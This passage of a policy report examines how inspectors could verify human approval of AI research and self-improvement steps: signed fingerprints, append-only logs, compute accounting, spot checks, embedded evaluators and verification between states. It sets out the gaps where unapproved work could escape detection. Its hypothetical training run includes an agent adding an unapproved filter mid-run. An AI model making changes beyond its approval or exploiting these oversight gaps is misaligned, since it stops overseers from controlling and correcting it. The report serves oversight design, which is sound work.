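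Kapoor and colleagues also question how close fully automated research is. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. The record is mixed, however, as GovAI cites an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. If the chasm persists, people will still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, which would slow the research and keep human approval meaningful.

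## Checking that an approval took place

Even a well-written approval rule does little if a developer can ignore it without anyone noticing. To check an approval, an inspector has to establish four things, each harder than the one before:

- A person signed.
- The signature came before the change took effect.
- The person reviewed the change in substance.
- No unapproved improvement happened anywhere else.

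| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person signed | A digital signature made with a key that only the approver holds | Whether the approver was free to refuse |
| The signature came first | A time stamp from an outside service, compared with the start of the work | Whether managers had already made the decision |
| The person reviewed the change | Written reasons, records of which files the approver opened, an interview | Whether the approver understood what they read |
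| Nothing unapproved happened elsewhere | Computing records, spot checks, reports from staff | Work that was small, or done somewhere the inspector didn't look |

### Signatures, fingerprints and records

A signed form proves little about software unless it identifies the exact version the approver agreed to. A developer can identify that version with a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same fingerprint.

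To prepare an approval, the developer's software would calculate fingerprints of the training code, the list of data and the safety case, and put them into a short statement. The approver would sign the statement with a private digital key, ideally stored on a device that only they carry. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody had altered the statement since. An outside service would add the time and its own signature, so the developer couldn't backdate the approval.

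The software would then put the approval in an append-only record, which lets people add entries but not change or remove old ones unnoticed. Each entry has a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

Here H is the fingerprint method and h(n) is the fingerprint of entry number n. If someone altered entry 40, its fingerprint and every later one would change. An outsider who regularly received the latest fingerprint could detect the alteration without seeing any of the research. Ginns and colleagues propose that the software gateway write the record, so that nobody has to rely on the AI's own account. They also propose keeping a full copy outside the company, which would be more useful in an investigation than fingerprints alone but would also be worth stealing.

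None of this requires a technical breakthrough. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, already identifies each saved version by a fingerprint.

### Matching approvals to computing use

These records cover only the work that somebody entered. An inspector can look for other work by starting from the computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips do and outsiders check it. The operator has to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few to allow a violation. Scher and Thiergart had large training runs in mind, but an inspector could also use the registry to check whether each block of research computing was approved.

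Suppose a developer has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Approved research accounts for 5 million, serving customers for 1.9 million, and maintenance and idle time for 0.2 million. That leaves 100,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 percent, unexplained. If these figures are right and a large training run needs at least a million chip-hours, an inspector can rule out an unapproved one.

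The inspector can't rule out a smaller improvement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed takes about 700 hours to perform that many operations, so the unexplained 1.4 percent would be enough for roughly 140 such projects.

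### Spot checks, interviews and whistleblowers

Spot checks can cover steps too small to show up in the computing totals. Suppose an inspector picks 300 changes at random and finds a valid approval for each. If 1 percent of all changes lacked an approval, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the true share is probably below 1 percent. But if agents made 20,000 changes a day, as in the earlier illustration, even a share of 0.5 percent would mean 100 unapproved changes a day.

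The inspector has to start from the changes and look for an approval for each one, because starting from the approvals would miss any change that nobody approved.

Interviews are the best way to find out whether an approver actually reviewed a change. An approver who studied the file should be able to explain what the change does, what worried them and what result would have made them refuse. An inspector can compare the approver's answers with those of the engineers who prepared the file. An approver's record of finding planted flaws would be stronger evidence than one good interview.

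Whistleblowers can report facts that aren't in any record, such as that managers expected a signature by Friday whatever the tests found. They need a way to reach a regulator directly, legal protection against dismissal, and an assurance that a confidentiality agreement doesn't forbid the report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law. A missing approval would count as a breach only if the law required approvals. Whistleblowing also depends on people working closely enough on the research to notice a problem, and fewer people will do so as AI agents take over more of it.

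### Tracing one training run

Suppose a developer requires a named executive to approve the code, data and safety case before any large training run starts. An inspector picks a model the developer finished in May and calculates its fingerprint directly from the weights on the developer's servers.

The fingerprint appears in the append-only record, in an entry for a run on 2,000 chips from April 6 to May 6. The entry also contains the fingerprint of the training code at the start of the run, which matches the one in an approval that the executive signed on April 3. An outside service time-stamped the approval two minutes later. So the executive's key signed an approval for that exact code three days before the run began.

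The inspector next checks that the run happened as recorded. Two thousand chips running for 30 days provide 1.44 million chip-hours, which fits the data center's power readings. The inspector then uses a separate, trusted computer to repeat a short stretch of the training from a saved copy of the half-finished model. The result matches, apart from tiny differences that are normal for such hardware. This is good evidence that the recorded code did that part of the training.

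On April 25, however, the code's fingerprint changed because an agent had added a filter for near-identical web pages. The run continued with the new code, and the record contains no approval for the filter. The engineers say that the April 3 approval allowed bug fixes, but a filter meant to make the model more capable is hard to describe as a bug fix. This is a breach if the company's rule requires step approval, but probably not if the executive had given a programme authorization for improvements to the data.

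The inspector also finds that the executive had the 140-page safety case open for 11 minutes, or less than five seconds a page. In an interview, the executive says that two colleagues briefed her for an hour, and she correctly describes the main risk and the test result that would have made her refuse. The colleagues separately confirm the briefing. Because the executive relied on two people who didn't sign, whether she carried out a review in substance depends on the standard in the rule.

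The inspector has now learned a lot about one run and almost nothing about the developer's other research.

### What evaluators can see now

The inspector in this example would be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Approvals are a company procedure, and the paper adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

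In September Amodei promised that embedded evaluators at Anthropic would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

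These terms are a clear improvement on those METR had agreed to earlier for a review it published on October 20. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions. But the review was based solely on Anthropic's own internal report, which would be a poor way to look for missing approvals.

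OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors.

| Assessor | Assignment | Terms that would affect a check of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models subvert their safeguards | Limits on publishing what employees say |
| Goodfire | Studies models' inner workings to help monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
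| METR | Looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Access to safety case documentation; no publishing of results on internal-only models |

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

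Two of these terms would matter a great deal for approvals. The first is Apollo's limit on publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an approver told Apollo that they had signed without reading the file, the public might never find out, though Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits on Apollo's work an essential part of the pilot. The second term is Transluce's restriction on internal-only models, which matters because those may be the models that do a company's most advanced research.

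An open letter from September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets a higher standard. Its more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want every frontier developer to embed several evaluators who are independent of it and protected from retaliation. The evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Any redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security and intellectual property.

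The letter calls for evaluators to examine companies' training and oversight practices, which could include approvals, but none of its five conditions mentions approvals of research steps. OpenAI's four assignments concern the behavior and inner workings of models and the quality of tests and monitoring, and none is an audit of who approved which step. Amodei's promise comes closest to such an audit, but METR could check an approval rule only if Anthropic had committed to follow one, so part of what is missing is the rule itself.

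Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This could be used to check approvals if the developer claimed that "a named person approved every change to this model's training before it took effect." Unlike most claims about AI safety, this one is specific enough that a single counterexample would disprove it.

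Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces financial and personnel ties between the forum's 12 member organizations and the AI industry. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the forum's own independence standard does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers.

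METR said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. The problem would also be smaller when checking signatures and time stamps, which leave little room for a friendly interpretation. It would be serious when judging whether an executive's 11 minutes and a briefing were enough.

### Verification between states

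A government can demand a company's records and punish the company for falsifying them, but it usually can't do this to another government. States that agreed to restrict AI self-improvement would therefore need evidence they could rely on without trusting each other. The September leaders' call asks for an institution that could "enable verification", but doesn't specify how.

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would check that declared projects are what the operator claims, and that no large data center or collection of chips is doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

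- security features inside the chips that log what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but those that rely on hardware still need a lot of development and testing. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that most approaches they examined need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access to data centers can often do without advanced technology. For example, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them.

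Inspectors can also restrict what chips can do. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, so they can answer users' questions but can't efficiently take part in a training run spread across many such groups. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes limits of this kind in its draft treaty, and notes that a data center's power use, heat and network traffic give some clues about what is happening inside.

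These methods work best for large training runs, which need many expensive chips from a supply chain with few manufacturers and a lot of electricity for months. An algorithmic improvement may be a few lines of code tested on a handful of chips. Researchers often can't observe such progress directly even when nobody is hiding it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually infer it from the capability gains that computing power doesn't account for, much as Cotra did. If capability triples while training compute doubles, algorithms have improved by a factor of 1.5. An inspector who made this calculation would learn that something had improved, but not when, how or with whose approval. The calculation is also too simple, because algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large training runs.

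*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that testing ideas at scale takes substantial computing power. This helps inspectors a little. An improvement that nobody noticed in a small experiment may need a large, visible run before it makes a frontier model better, and an inspector could ask to see the approval then.

A human decision is hard to detect, because a data center uses the same electricity whether or not anybody approved the work. A foreign inspector could check for a signed approval, but it would be little evidence of restraint, because a government that wanted the model would approve the work.

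Automated research makes the problem worse because AIs that do research are easy to copy and much harder to find than people. While people do most of the research, inspectors can identify the relatively small group with the necessary skills and interview them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate the work, although governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

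### Secrets and security

Thorough checks require access to what developers and governments most want to protect. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly, and an inspector would need that information to match approvals to computing use. Every extra person with access to the weights or training methods could also leak them or have their computer hacked by a spy. Baker and colleagues add that careless verification could slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls the monitoring.

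Fingerprints solve part of this problem, since an outsider can use them to confirm that the approved code matches the code in the run without reading either. But judging whether a review was adequate requires reading the file. The inspector could do that on the company's premises and publish only the conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the inspector, as they already have to trust METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

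A law could list facts that no company may redact, so that the public has to take less on trust. The list could include how many changes an inspector checked and how many lacked a valid approval, since these numbers would hardly help a competitor.

### Whether to audit approvals or replace them

Some of this evidence suggests that an approval rule can't be verified and that governments should limit computing power or capability instead. Inspectors can check a limit on computing power by counting chips, without having to judge what an executive understood. The argument is strongest between rival states, which have little reason to trust each other's signed approvals.

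But computing power is only a proxy for what people fear. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect verification of a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger. *The Closing Window* warns that a much more efficient way of building AI could make thresholds for training compute obsolete. A limit on capability would avoid this problem, but inspectors would have to find and test every capable model, including those a company uses only internally. Checking compliance with either limit wouldn't show whether anyone had examined the changes an AI made within it.

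The opposite conclusion is that auditing approvals is routine and good enough. In the industries it regulates, the US Food and Drug Administration requires electronic records to keep a time-stamped log of changes without obscuring earlier entries, and signatures to state the signer's name, the time and the purpose, such as review or approval. Public companies hire auditors to check their financial controls every year. These systems deter carelessness and give investigators a starting point, even though nobody can prove that every signer paid attention.

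Audits can also fail badly. Auditors approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. A whistleblower and journalists had raised the alarm first. AI audits would have the added difficulty that AI changes much faster than a company's accounts.

Within one country, auditing seems good enough for large training runs and successor models, which are few and leave plenty of evidence. When a developer takes thousands of small steps, auditors can estimate how often it breaks the rule but can't show that it never does. Under a ban between states, inspectors would do better to verify computing power first and treat approval records as supporting evidence.

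In the United States, nobody may fly an aircraft after maintenance until an authorized person has approved its return to service and the required entry is in the maintenance record. An AI law could likewise forbid a developer to use a new model for research until the record contains an approval that matches the model's fingerprint. This would make the inspector's job easier, because a missing approval would itself be a violation, and it would give the developer a strong reason to keep complete records.
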